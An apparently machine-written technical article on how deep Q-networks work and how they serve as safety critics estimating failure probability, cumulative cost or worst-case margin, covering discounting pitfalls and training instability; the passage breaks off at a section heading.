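# Deep Q-networks as danger estimators: predicting the long-run cost of unsafe actions

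## How a deep Q-network learns to predict future outcomes

A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that takes a description of a situation and predicts, with one number for each available action, how things will turn out in the long run after that action. DQNs are a method in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the consequences of its choices. Researchers at the London company DeepMind introduced the method in 2013 with a program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen image. In a game, the network predicts the score still to come. If engineers replace the score with a danger signal, the same training produces an estimate of later harm, and the network is usually called a safety critic. A safety critic works in nearly the same way as the game-playing network, and its training can fail in the same ways.

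### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning divides a task between an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which is everything the agent cannot change at will. At each time step, the agent receives the *state*, a description of the present situation, and picks an *action*. One step later, it receives a *reward*, which is a single number, and a new state. For a robot in a maze, the state is the square it stands on, the actions are steps in the four directions, and the reward is 1 for the step that leads out of the maze and 0 for every other step. One run from the start to the exit is an *episode*. The robot's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The rule may involve chance, such as going in each direction a quarter of the time.

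The state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. Sutton and Barto (2018) call this the Markov property in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook. The robot's square has this property because how the robot got there does not affect what happens next. A single photograph of a ball in flight is not enough, since it does not show which way the ball is moving.

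The total of the rewards from some moment to the end of the episode is the *return*. In the maze a plain total is a poor guide: every run that ends in escape earns exactly 1, whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand. The usual remedy is a *discount factor*, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies an outcome for every step it lies in the future:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

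With γ = 0.9, an escape on the next step is worth 1, and an escape on the tenth step is worth 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. Penalties shrink with delay in the same way. In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, a cart has to keep a hinged pole upright, and the only reward is −1 when the pole falls, so the return is closer to zero the longer the pole stays up.

A *Q-value* is the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and then following a stated policy, where "expected" means averaged over all chance outcomes. The Q-value depends on that policy, so the same step from the same square has a much higher Q-value for a robot that then heads straight for the exit than for one that wanders at random.

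### The Bellman equation and the Q-learning update

Q-values would be hard to learn if each estimate had to wait for the end of an episode. A simple property of the return avoids the wait. Everything after the first reward in the sum above is itself a return, the one that starts a step later, multiplied by γ:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

Now take the average of both sides, for an agent that takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows the policy π. The left side becomes the Q-value of *a* in *s*. On the right, the agent has reached some next state *s′*, where π picks an action *a′*, and the average return from there on is by definition the Q-value of *a′* in *s′*. So

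$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma\, Q^{\pi}(s',a') \,\right]$$

This is the Bellman equation. In words: the value of an action is the reward it brings at once, plus the discounted value of whatever the policy does next. If the agent follows the best possible policy, it will by definition take the most valuable action in the next state, and the equation becomes

$$Q^{*}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^{*}(s',a') \,\right]$$

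Chris Watkins turned this second equation into a learning rule in 1989 and called it Q-learning. The program keeps a table with one estimate for each pair of state and action, and the estimates may start out arbitrary. After every step the program computes the right-hand side from the reward it has just received and from its own table, and treats the result as a *target*. It then moves the old estimate a small part of the way towards the target. The learning rate α sets how large a part:

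$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\right]$$

Suppose the table's estimate for stepping north from some square of the maze is 0.50. The robot steps north, receives a reward of 0, and reaches a square whose best action has an estimated value of 0.80. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72. The old estimate is 0.22 below the target, so with a learning rate of 0.1 it rises by 0.022, to 0.522. If the target stayed at 0.72, ten such updates would bring the estimate to about 0.64.

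Learning from a target that contains an estimate from the same table is called *bootstrapping*. It lets the program learn from every step, but knowledge spreads slowly. When the robot first finds the exit, only the value of the last move changes. The value of the move before it rises the next time the robot passes that way, and so on back towards the start. One alternative is to use several real rewards before relying on an estimate. In a grid example from Sutton and Barto, a ten-step version raises the values of the last ten moves after one success, while the one-step version raises only the value of the last move.

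When Q-learning stores its estimates in a table, they converge to the true values of the best policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks suitably.

### From a table to a network

A table of action values for a maze with a hundred squares and four moves per square has four hundred entries. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimated that solving its Bellman equation would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of their day. An Atari screen has 210 by 160 pixels in 128 colours, so the number of possible images is some 70,000 digits long. Most of those images never occur, but the ones that do rarely repeat exactly. A table entry changes only when the agent visits that exact state, so what the agent learns there does not carry over to a state that differs by one pixel. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing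 Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave this lack of generalisation as the reason the basic method is impractical.

A neural network replaces the table with a function, Q(s,a;θ), where θ is the network's adjustable weights. All states share these weights, so adjusting them after one state also changes the outputs for similar states. An earlier program that learned with a small network, TD-Gammon, reached a superhuman level at backgammon in the 1990s, but attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and checkers did less well. Theorists also showed that Q-learning with a network could diverge, with its estimates growing without limit. Most researchers then turned to simpler functions with better convergence guarantees.

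The 2013 paper and its fuller 2015 version, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, made the combination work. The network takes in the last four screens, each reduced to a grey image of 84 by 84 pixels, because a single screen doesn't show where the ball is heading. In the 2015 version, three convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, feed a layer of 512 units. The last layer has one output for each of the 4 to 18 actions the game allows, so a single run gives all the Q-values. Earlier designs took the action as an input and needed a separate run for each one.

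Training repeats the following loop.

1. With a small probability ε the agent takes a random action. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q-value.
2. The program stores the step as a record of state, action, reward and next state in a *replay buffer*.
3. It draws 32 records at random from the buffer.
4. For each record it computes a target. If the episode ended there, the target is the reward alone. If not, it is the reward plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state, according to a *target network*, an older copy of the network with weights θ⁻.
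5. It adjusts the weights θ slightly, so that the network's output for the recorded state and action moves closer to the target.
6. Every C steps it copies the current weights into the target network.

The fifth step reduces a loss, the average squared distance between target and prediction:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^{-}) - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2\right]$$

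The training update treats the target as a constant, although a network also produced it. Otherwise, training could reduce the loss by lowering the estimate for the later state to match the earlier one. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) explains that value has to flow from later states to earlier ones.

The replay buffer, which held the most recent million frames in these experiments, addresses a problem that ordinary neural network training does not have. Successive game screens are nearly identical, and what the agent sees depends on what it currently does. Mnih and colleagues give the example of an agent whose best action is currently to move left. Nearly all its new data come from the left side of the screen until the best action switches to moving right, and then most come from the right side. Training on random samples from the buffer breaks up the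 runs of similar screens and averages over many past versions of the policy. It also uses each record many times. Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that the buffer gives a rare, important event the same chance of selection as an unimportant one and discards the oldest records regardless of what they contain.

Deep Q-networks did not have a target network until 2015. Without one, an update that raises the estimated value of an action usually raises the estimates for the next state too, because the two screens look similar. That raises the target, which leads to another increase. The target network is a frozen copy of the Q-network that keeps the target fixed for a while, so the Q-network can move toward it.

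The agent sometimes acts at random because if it always took the action it currently rated highest, it would never learn what the other actions lead to. The probability of a random action, ε, fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and then stayed there. The discount factor was 0.99. The agent chose an action on every fourth frame of a game that runs at 60 frames a second, so a reward a hundred decisions away, or a little under seven seconds, counted for about 37 percent of its full value. Mnih and colleagues also set every positive reward to 1 and every negative one to −1 so that they could use the same learning rate for all games. As a result, the network could not distinguish a large loss from a small one.

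### Results on Atari games

In 2013 the team tested the network on seven games, with the same settings except for one detail in Space Invaders. It beat an expert human player on Breakout, Enduro and Pong, averaging 168 points in Breakout against the human's 31. In Seaquest it averaged 1,705 against the human's 28,010. Two years later, the team trained it on 49 games, with about 38 days' worth of play on each. It outscored the best earlier learning methods on 43 games and reached more than 75 percent of a professional games tester's score on 29. It still did poorly on games that need long plans, such as Montezuma's Revenge. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, reported that performance got much worse when the team switched off the replay buffer. Later systems did much better, and *Learning to Play* (2026) dates success on 57 Atari games to 2020.

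The 2015 paper tracks the network's outputs through a rally of Pong. While the ball flies towards the paddle, all actions have a value of about 0.7. A moment later the value of "up" is still high, but the value of "down" has dropped to −0.9, because moving down would miss the ball and lose a point. The network has predicted the loss before it happens and assigned it to the one action that would cause it, which is what a safety critic has to do.

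During training, the game scores fluctuated wildly while the average predicted Q-value rose smoothly, and in 2013 Mnih and colleagues recommended the average Q-value as the steadier measure of progress. The smooth curve shows that the estimates are not diverging, but it doesn't show whether they match what later happens.

The replay buffer and target network are still standard. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) teaches both, and *Data-driven simulator of multi-animal behavior with unknown dynamics* (2025) uses both, with a buffer that samples informative records more often and a correction for the bias from taking the best of several noisy estimates. PQN, an algorithm from *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024), departs most clearly from this design. It keeps Q-learning but drops the target network and the large buffer, and it trains on Atari games 50 times faster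 than the traditional pipeline.

### The best policy or a given policy

Q-learning estimates the value of the best policy whatever the agent actually does while it gathers data. The maximum in the target brings this about, since it assumes a perfect choice at the next state even if the agent went on to do something foolish there. A close relative, SARSA, uses the action that the policy really took next:

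$$\text{Q-learning target: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad \text{SARSA target: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

SARSA is named after the record its update uses: state, action, reward, state, action. In the earlier example, the robot stepped north to a square where the best action is worth 0.80. Suppose it then took a different action, worth 0.20. The SARSA target is 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18, so the estimate for stepping north falls from 0.50 to 0.468, whereas Q-learning raised it to 0.522. The two rules move the estimate in opposite directions because they estimate different quantities. A variant called Expected SARSA averages the values of all the possible next actions, weighted by the policy's probability of taking each one. If the robot chose between those two actions with equal probability, the target would be 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45.

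A state's value under one policy can differ greatly from its value under the optimal policy, as a small grid world in Sutton and Barto's book shows. The agent moves around a five-by-five board, loses a point whenever it bumps into the edge, and collects 10 points or 5 points on leaving two special squares. With a discount factor of 0.9, the centre square has a value of 0.7 for an agent that moves at random. By the Bellman equation, this is 0.9 times the average value of the four neighbouring squares (2.3, 0.7, 0.4 and −0.4), or 0.675 before rounding. For an agent that plays perfectly, the best neighbour has a value of 19.8, so the centre has a value of 0.9 × 19.8, or 17.8. A danger estimate also depends on which policy the agent is assumed to follow.

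### Continuous actions: actor and critic

A deep Q-network has one output for each action, so it needs a finite list of actions. A joystick provides such a list, but a steering wheel or a robot's motor does not, because an angle or a torque can take any value in a range. Dividing each range into steps soon becomes impractical, because an arm with seven joints and ten settings per joint has ten million combinations. Without a list, finding the maximum in the target requires a search through a continuous space at every training step.

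*Actor-critic* methods avoid the search by training two networks. The critic is a Q-network of the older design, which takes the state and one particular action as inputs and outputs a single Q-value. The actor is the policy: it takes a state and outputs an action, or a probability distribution from which the program draws one. To build the critic's target, the program feeds the next state to the actor, takes the action *a′* that comes out, and uses

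$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'), \qquad a' \text{ from the actor}$$

This target has the same form as the SARSA target, except that *a′* comes from the current actor instead of the stored transition. The replay buffer can therefore include data from earlier policies.

The actor learns from the critic. Because the critic is a smooth function of the action, its gradient shows which small change of action would raise its output. Suppose the actor steers two degrees to the left in some state, and the critic's output there would rise by 0.05 for each further degree. The program then adjusts the actor's weights so that it steers slightly further left in that state and in similar ones. Training alternates between updating the critic to estimate the value of the current actor's behaviour and updating the actor to choose actions that the critic rates more highly. After enough rounds, the actor approximately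 selects the action with the highest estimated value, as the maximum did in Q-learning.

Most safety critics train this way because robots and vehicles use continuous commands. Their estimates depend on how a particular actor will behave, so they become outdated if the actor changes and the critic is not updated to match.

### Why training can become unstable

Deep Q-networks and most safety critics combine a function with shared weights instead of a table, bootstrapping, and *off-policy* data, which comes from a policy other than the one whose value the program is learning. Sutton called this combination the "deadly triad". Any two of the three are usually manageable, but with all three, the estimates can grow without limit even when every true value is zero.

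A small example, which Sutton and Barto trace to John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy in 1996, shows how value estimates can diverge. Two states share a single weight *w*, and their estimated values are *w* and 2*w*. There are no rewards, so both true values are 0. Suppose *w* starts at 0.50, the discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.1, and the data contain only the step from the first state to the second. The target for the first state is 0.9 × 1.00 = 0.90, so the first update raises *w* from 0.50 to 0.54. This also raises the second state's estimated value to 1.08, which raises the next target. Every update multiplies *w* by 1.08, and after 100 updates it is about 1,100.

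The growth stops if any one of the three ingredients is removed. In a table, the two states have separate values, and the first settles at 0.90, which is wrong but stable. Without bootstrapping, the target is the actual return, 0, and *w* shrinks by a tenth with each update. With data from the policy under study, the records also show that the episode ends with no reward after the second state. That update pulls 2*w* towards 0 and multiplies *w* by 0.6, which far outweighs the factor of 1.08. Off-policy data cause the growth by leaving out this correction. The program keeps using the second state's value in its targets, but the policy that collected the data acted differently in that state, so the value is never checked against what would follow under the policy being studied. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018), a study of when the combination harms deep Q-networks,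 also traces the danger to next-state estimates that training uses as targets but does not update often enough.

The example also shows the limits of a target network. With a frozen copy, the target stays at 0.90, and a hundred updates bring *w* to 0.90 instead of 1,100. But at the next copy the target moves to 1.62, and *w* starts climbing again. The frozen copy slows the feedback but does not remove its cause. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, attributes the underlying problem to bootstrapping, which does not minimise any fixed quantity and so need not converge.

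Deep Q-networks often train stably in practice. Mnih and colleagues saw no divergence in any of their seven games in 2013, though they had no theory to explain it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews a 2023 proof that provides a partial explanation. It shows that the algorithm converges to the true Q-values as the replay buffer grows, with an error that shrinks like one over the square root of the buffer's size, provided that the network can represent those values. Nobody can check this condition on a real task, because the true Q-values are unknown.

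Other work changes the network instead. *CrossQ* (2019), on continuous control, found that target networks are unnecessary with careful normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. PQN also relies on normalisation and, according to *Hadamax Encoding* (2025), which builds on it, combines this with targets that blend in many steps of real reward and with fresh data from many games running in parallel. Each of the three changes weakens one member of the triad. Fresh data are easy to get in a simulator, but a safety critic often has to learn from a fixed record of past driving or medical treatment, which is entirely off-policy and cannot be supplemented with fresh data.

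## Choosing what the number measures

A deep Q-network predicts the long-run total of whatever signal is in its training data, so anyone building a danger estimate must first choose that signal, which determines what the output means. An output of 0.05 could mean a 5 percent chance of a crash, five cents of expected damage or five centimetres of clearance, and a limit that makes sense for one is useless for the others.

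### A penalty in the reward or a separate network

The simplest way to make an agent careful is to train one network on the task reward, minus a large penalty whenever the agent enters a *failure state*, a state that counts as the harm to avoid. If the penalty is large enough, the best policy generally avoids failure. But the Q-value then combines gain and danger, and nobody can separate them afterwards. Suppose a delivery robot loses 100 points for a crash. An action with a Q-value of 5 may bring 5 points with no risk of a crash, or 15 points along with a 10 percent chance of one.

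Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) raised this objection in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, using the example of a chemical plant whose reward is its yield. A penalty for explosions steers the controller away from them, but it doesn't measure how likely an explosion is, and it requires expressing the value of human lives in units of yield.

The size of the penalty also matters. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, trained Q-networks to steer a moving point past several obstacles to a target box. With a penalty equal to the reward for reaching the target, the network learned a decent policy, although its paths often ran close to the obstacles. With a penalty a tenth as large, it learned much more slowly than the team's method, which uses no penalty. In a harder layout with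 two thin obstacles, the penalty version still crashed when it started in the central region. The comparison somewhat favours the team's method, which had a discount factor of 0.9999, while the penalty version had 0.95.

Geibel and Wysotzki defined the risk of a state as the probability that the agent, following a given policy, ever enters a failure state from there, and they showed that this probability is an ordinary expected return. The danger signal is 1 at the failure, which ends the episode, and 0 at every other step. A run's total is therefore 1 if it fails and 0 otherwise, so the average total is the fraction of runs that fail. The program keeps separate estimates for the task reward and the risk, and updates both after every step, as in Q-learning. To choose an action, it multiplies the task value by a weight and subtracts the risk. The weight starts at 0, so the agent first learns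 the least risky policy. The weight then rises in small steps until the risk in some state exceeds the user's limit.

They tested this on a grid of 36 squares, with failure squares along two edges and a 21 percent chance that any move goes astray. The risk limit was 13 percent. The least risky policy kept all 25 other squares under the limit, while the policy with the highest reward put two of them over it. With a weight of 0.64, the algorithm found a policy between these two that also kept all 25 under the limit.

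If both estimates use the same discount factor, this weighting leads to the same policies as a penalty of 1 divided by the weight. A weight of 0.64 corresponds to a penalty of about 1.6 when reaching a goal earns a reward of 1. But without a separate risk estimate to compare with 13 percent, nobody would have known that 1.6 was the right size.

A separate network can also have its own discount factor and be reused on new tasks. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) trained a safety critic in a setting that tolerated failures, then used it to constrain a robot that was learning a new task. The critic can be reused because its output contains no task reward, whereas every value from a single network trained with a penalty depends on the old task's reward.

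### Failure probability

The most common safety critic estimates the failure probability, the chance of ever reaching a failure state after a given action. Write *f(s)* = 1 if *s* is a failure state and 0 otherwise. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, and Srinivasan and colleagues use the same recursive equation:

$$Q_F(s,a) = f(s) + (1 - f(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_F(s',a')\right]$$

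The value is 1 in a failure state, where later events are ignored, and otherwise the discounted average of the possible next values. Suppose an action leads straight to failure 2 percent of the time and otherwise to a state where the policy's next action has a failure probability of 5 percent. With a discount factor of 1, the action's failure probability is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 6.9 percent.

The factor (1 − *f*) ends the episode at the first failure. Otherwise, a run with two failures would contribute 2 to the average, and the result would no longer be a probability. If the discount factor is also 1, the value is exactly the probability of a future violation, as Thananjeyan and colleagues note. The recursion also distinguishes the critic from an ordinary classifier. A classifier trained on safety labels can recognise a fallen robot, but it takes a chain of updates to carry the label back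 to the stumble that caused the fall.

Failure probability needs only a yes-or-no label for each state, which is easier to supply than a scale of harm. Users can understand a limit on it without knowing how the network works, and they can check the estimate against the share of runs that fail. But it counts all failures equally, and the network learns nothing from a near miss. Training also requires examples of failure, which may be rare.

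In *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024) use a stricter version for harms that must never happen. Its value is 1 if the policy has any chance of leading to failure and 0 otherwise. They assume that each action has one fixed result. With random disturbances, almost every action would score 1.

### Expected cumulative cost

Some harm comes in degrees and adds up, such as wear on a machine, time spent over a speed limit or a patient's total dose. Here each state has a cost *c(s)* of zero or more, and the network estimates the expected total:

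$$Q_C(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[c(s) + \gamma\, Q_C(s',a')\right]$$

This is the ordinary Bellman equation with cost in place of reward. The expected total cost it defines is the danger measure in *constrained Markov decision processes*, a standard framework in which the agent maximises its reward while keeping that cost below a fixed limit. Failure probability is the special case in which the cost is 1 at a failure and the episode ends there.

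With expected cost, a wreck counts for more than a scratch, and engineers can set the limit in the units of the harm, such as euros. But it is an average, so a limit of 1 per run holds both when every run costs 1 and when 99 runs cost nothing and the hundredth costs 100. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) seeks a stronger guarantee because methods that bound an expected cost satisfy the safety constraint only on average.

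The critic in *SCPO* (Mhamed and Gu, 2023) estimates the probability that an episode's total cost stays within the limit, so 1 means safe. This probability depends on the cost so far, so Mhamed and Gu add that to the state. In their example, an episode lasts ten steps, one of two states costs 1 per step, and the limit is 5. The best plan is to stay in the costly state for five steps and then leave. An agent that sees only its current state can't carry out this plan because it doesn't know how much cost it has accumulated.

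### Worst future margin

The third measure comes from control theory, where *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* is a method for computing the states from which a system can stay out of trouble. It starts from a *margin*, ℓ(*s*), which says how far the state is from failure. For a robot among obstacles, the margin can be the distance to the nearest obstacle, with a minus sign once the robot has hit it. The quantity of interest is the smallest margin at any future moment, if the robot does its best to keep that margin large:

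$$Q_M(s,a) = \min\left\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a'} Q_M(s',a')\right\}$$

The minimum replaces the sum in the Bellman equation. If the robot is 50 centimetres from the wall now and will come within 20 centimetres later even on its best path, the value is 20. A negative value means failure is unavoidable. Castellano and colleagues give the example of a car one metre from a wall and heading towards it at 100 miles an hour. Its current margin is a metre, but its value is negative because no action can stop the car in time.

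Control engineers have long solved this equation on a grid of states, but the work grows so quickly with the number of variables that it becomes impractical beyond about five or six. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the equation so that Q-learning could solve it approximately. They checked the results against exact solutions on small problems and then applied the method to simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions. Their change was to add a discount factor in an unusual place:

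$$Q_M(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\left\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a'} Q_M(s',a')\right\}$$

With γ = 1 this is the previous equation. With a smaller γ, the current margin counts for more.

A margin gives the network a training signal at every step, even if no run ever fails, and it distinguishes a pass at 5 centimetres from a pass at 50. However, somebody has to define it. Distance is a natural choice for collisions, but it's hard to say how far an open bag of sweets is from spilling. For that task, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, trained a classifier on images of safe and unsafe scenes and used its output as the margin. This margin has no physical unit, and only its sign has a clear meaning. They computed the safety values inside a *world model*, a network that predicts what the robot would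 observe next, so errors in that model can affect the values, as Cao and Bansal (2026) point out in *When World Models Lie*.

### How the three measures rank the same two actions

Suppose a warehouse robot with 60 centimetres of clearance can take a ramp or a narrow aisle to reach open floor, where it is out of danger. On the ramp it normally stays 50 centimetres from the edge, but in 1 run out of 100 it skids, ends up 10 centimetres over the edge and falls, which costs €5,000. In the aisle it normally stays 5 centimetres from the shelves, but in 1 run out of 100 it drifts 10 centimetres into a shelf, which costs €200. The run ends after either accident, and the discount factor is 1.

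| Measure | Ramp | Aisle | Safer action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 0.01 | 0.01 | neither |
| Expected cumulative cost | €50 | €2 | aisle |
| Worst future margin, averaged over chance | 49.4 cm | 4.85 cm | ramp |

The margin of 49.4 (0.99 × 50 − 0.01 × 10) favours the ramp because of the 99 uneventful runs, and doesn't reflect the difference in damage. Expected cost favours the aisle because of that difference, but leaves out how close the robot comes to the shelves on a normal day. Clearance might matter more for a robot with worn wheels, since a little extra drift would turn many of the 5-centimetre passes into accidents.

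The number also depends on how chance is treated. Rao and colleagues let an imagined opponent pick the worst disturbance instead of averaging over disturbances. By that rule both actions have a margin of −10 centimetres, so the ramp is no longer preferred. A worst-case margin suits a system with small, bounded disturbances, but where rare accidents are always possible, every action counts as a failure.

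### What discounting does to a threshold

Most safety critics use a discount factor γ below 1, so their score depends on how soon a failure would happen as well as how likely it is. A failure that is certain to happen in *n* steps scores γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, a failure that is certain to happen in 300 steps scores 0.049, so a rule that accepts actions scoring below 0.05 would accept an action that leads to it.

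Hsu and colleagues interpret the discounted score as the probability that failure comes before a random stopping time, as does *λ-Reachability* (2026), a paper on humanoid robot safety. At every step, the imagined episode continues with probability γ and otherwise stops. With γ = 0.99, it lasts about 100 steps on average. A run that stops before the failure counts as safe, so the discounted score can never exceed the true failure probability, as Geibel and Wysotzki observed. The table shows how far ahead a failure that is certain to happen must lie for its score to fall below a limit of 0.05. The times assume 20 decisions a second, the rate in Nakamura and colleagues' simulated car.

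| Discount factor | Score of a certain failure 100 steps ahead | Score 300 steps ahead | Furthest certain failure that scores at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.006 | below 0.000001 | 58 steps (3 seconds) |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.049 | 298 steps (15 seconds) |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 2,994 steps (2.5 minutes) |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 29,955 steps (25 minutes) |

Discounting can also give a lower score to the action that is more likely to end in failure. With γ = 0.99, a 4 percent chance of failure at the next step scores about 0.04, while a certain failure in 400 steps scores 0.018, so an agent that picks the lower score chooses the certain failure.

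This isn't always a mistake. Srinivasan and colleagues use the discount factor on purpose, to limit how far back in time the failure signal travels. If a robot falls after 300 steps, its first step may have had little to do with it, since the robot chooses many more actions in between. A filter that checks every action will also get a higher score as the failure comes nearer, though this helps only if a safe action still exists by then. A 15-second horizon is enough for a robot that needs two seconds to stop, but a drone that has to turn back ten minutes before its battery runs out needs a much longer one.

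Discounting shrinks a cumulative cost. A cost of 1 on each of 1,000 steps adds up to 1,000 without discounting, but to only about 100 with γ = 0.99. An engineer who applies a whole-run budget to the discounted total will allow far too much cost.

Discounting causes the most trouble when the number measures the worst margin, because the sign of that margin determines whether a state counts as safe. Suppose a vehicle has a margin of 10 metres now and at every step until it unavoidably ends up 1 metre inside an obstacle. In the discounted equation, its value *n* steps before the collision is 10 − 11γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, this is negative for the last nine steps and positive before that, so the estimate rates the vehicle as safe ten steps before an unavoidable crash. With γ = 0.9999, the warning starts about 950 steps ahead. Castellano and colleagues point out more generally that an approximately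 safe set of states need not be safe. The usual correction is a stricter threshold, which also blocks harmless actions.

Two papers try to keep the discount without this error. In *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026) replace the margin with a running cost that is exactly zero outside a target region and negative inside it. Because the discount weights are positive, they can shrink a negative total but can't change its sign, so the value is below zero exactly when the system can reach the region. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) also aims for an equation whose discounted solution keeps the correct boundary. Both results concern exact solutions, but a trained network can hardly distinguish very small values from zero. With γ = 0.99, an event 1,000 steps away contributes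 only about 0.00004 of its full size.

Hsu and colleagues instead err on the side of caution. Their estimate includes a goal, and a state counts as good only if the agent can reach the goal without failing on the way. An imagined episode that stops before the agent reaches the goal counts against the state. They proved that the exact solution never marks a bad state as good, whatever the discount factor, and that it correctly marks more of the good states as the factor rises. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a discounted probability of safe arrival that errs in the same direction. With γ = 0.99, an agent that is certain to arrive safely in 300 steps scores only 0.049, so an agent with such an estimate avoids long trips. The proof by Hsu and colleagues doesn't cover the network's errors. In a simulated lunar landing, they measured a false-success rate of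 20 percent, where a false success is a state that the network rated as good but from which its own policy failed.

### What goes wrong without discounting

Setting the discount factor to 1 avoids the distortion caused by discounting and gives exactly the right definition of a failure probability. However, the recursive equation may then have many solutions, only one of which is the true probability.

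Take a robot in a safe spot with two actions. "Wait" leaves it where it is. "Go" takes it to a safe exit, with a 1 percent chance of failure on the way. The lowest possible risk is 0, because the robot can wait forever. Without discounting, the equations for the least risky behaviour are

$$Q(\text{go}) = 0.01 \qquad Q(\text{wait}) = \min\{Q(\text{wait}),\ Q(\text{go})\}$$

The second equation holds for any value of "wait" from 0 to 0.01, so the result of training depends on the starting estimate. An estimate that starts in this range stays where it is. One that starts higher, at 0.5 for example, falls to 0.01 and stops there. Then "wait" and "go" look equally dangerous, and an agent that picks the action with the lowest estimated danger may choose "go".

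A discount factor γ below 1 removes the ambiguity. The estimate for "wait" must then equal γ times itself or something smaller, and only 0 satisfies that. With discounting, the update is a *contraction*, meaning that each application shrinks the difference between any two candidate solutions to at most γ times its previous size. There can therefore be only one solution, and repeated updates converge to it. Without discounting, the update may leave the difference unchanged.

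The worst margin has the same problem. For a parked robot with a clearance of 50 centimetres, the undiscounted equation for its value V is V = min(50, V). Every number up to 50 satisfies this, including −1,000, which is why Fisac and colleagues needed a discounted version.

Computer scientists who verify systems have worked with these equations for much longer. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) states that the true probability of reaching a set of states is the smallest solution, and that a value of 1 everywhere is always a solution. Every wrong solution for a failure probability therefore overstates the danger, which can hide the safe action, as in the robot's case, or lead a filter to refuse every action. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (2024) gives the condition that removes the wrong solutions when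 the discount factor is 1. For danger, the condition is that the value is zero in every group of states that the system never leaves and in which it never fails. Waiting forever keeps the system in such a group, and setting the value there to 0 gives the right answer in the example. In a real task, though, finding all of these groups would require knowing in advance where the system is safe.

Castellano and colleagues found that a small part of that knowledge can be enough. They trained an undiscounted critic to keep a simulated pendulum from falling past the horizontal, and gave it a small set of examples near the upright position that they knew to be safe. Without these examples, training tended to collapse into the solution that marks everything as unsafe. They proved that every other solution of their yes-or-no equation describes a region in which the system can stay safe forever. Their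 critic caused fewer failures during training than the discounted method of Fisac and colleagues, though only on this simple system.

The ambiguity also disappears if every episode has to end, because then the agent can't wait forever. Geibel and Wysotzki used a discount factor of 1 for this reason when they controlled a tank in a chemical plant over a fixed number of steps. Dead-end discovery, which looks for medical states from which death is certain, also relies on the fact that hospital stays end.

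### Raising the discount factor during training

For tasks without a natural end, the usual remedy is to start with a low discount factor and raise it towards 1 during training. Hsu and colleagues started at 0.8 and halved the distance to 1 after every twentieth of the training, reaching a ceiling of 0.999999 for the last tenth. In their example of a moving point, the region that the estimate marked as good started as a small area around the target and grew until it nearly matched the true region.

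The example of the waiting robot shows why this helps. If the estimate for "wait" starts too high, each full update multiplies the error by the discount factor. The error halves in about three updates with a factor of 0.8, 69 with 0.99, and nearly 7,000 with 0.9999. Low factors therefore quickly remove the effect of arbitrary starting values. Each later stage starts from the previous stage's solution, which is already close to the new one, so little error is left to correct at the slower rate. Hsu and colleagues reported that when they started with a factor as high as 0.99, training became extremely slow and the network didn't learn the values well. In most of their experiments they also set the network's initial outputs to the current margins, which is another way to avoid arbitrary starting values.

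In the schedule's last stage, where the factor is 0.999999, an error of this kind takes about 690,000 full updates to halve. Training will barely correct a mistake that arises late, so the final estimate depends on the earlier stages having gone well.

Geibel and Wysotzki suggested keeping two risk estimates for every state, one discounted and one undiscounted. The agent learns its behaviour from the discounted estimate, which is stable, and the user compares the undiscounted estimate with the limit. Keeping both adds little work because the agent learns them from the same data, and the limit can still be read as a probability.

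## Choosing whose future behaviour the estimate assumes

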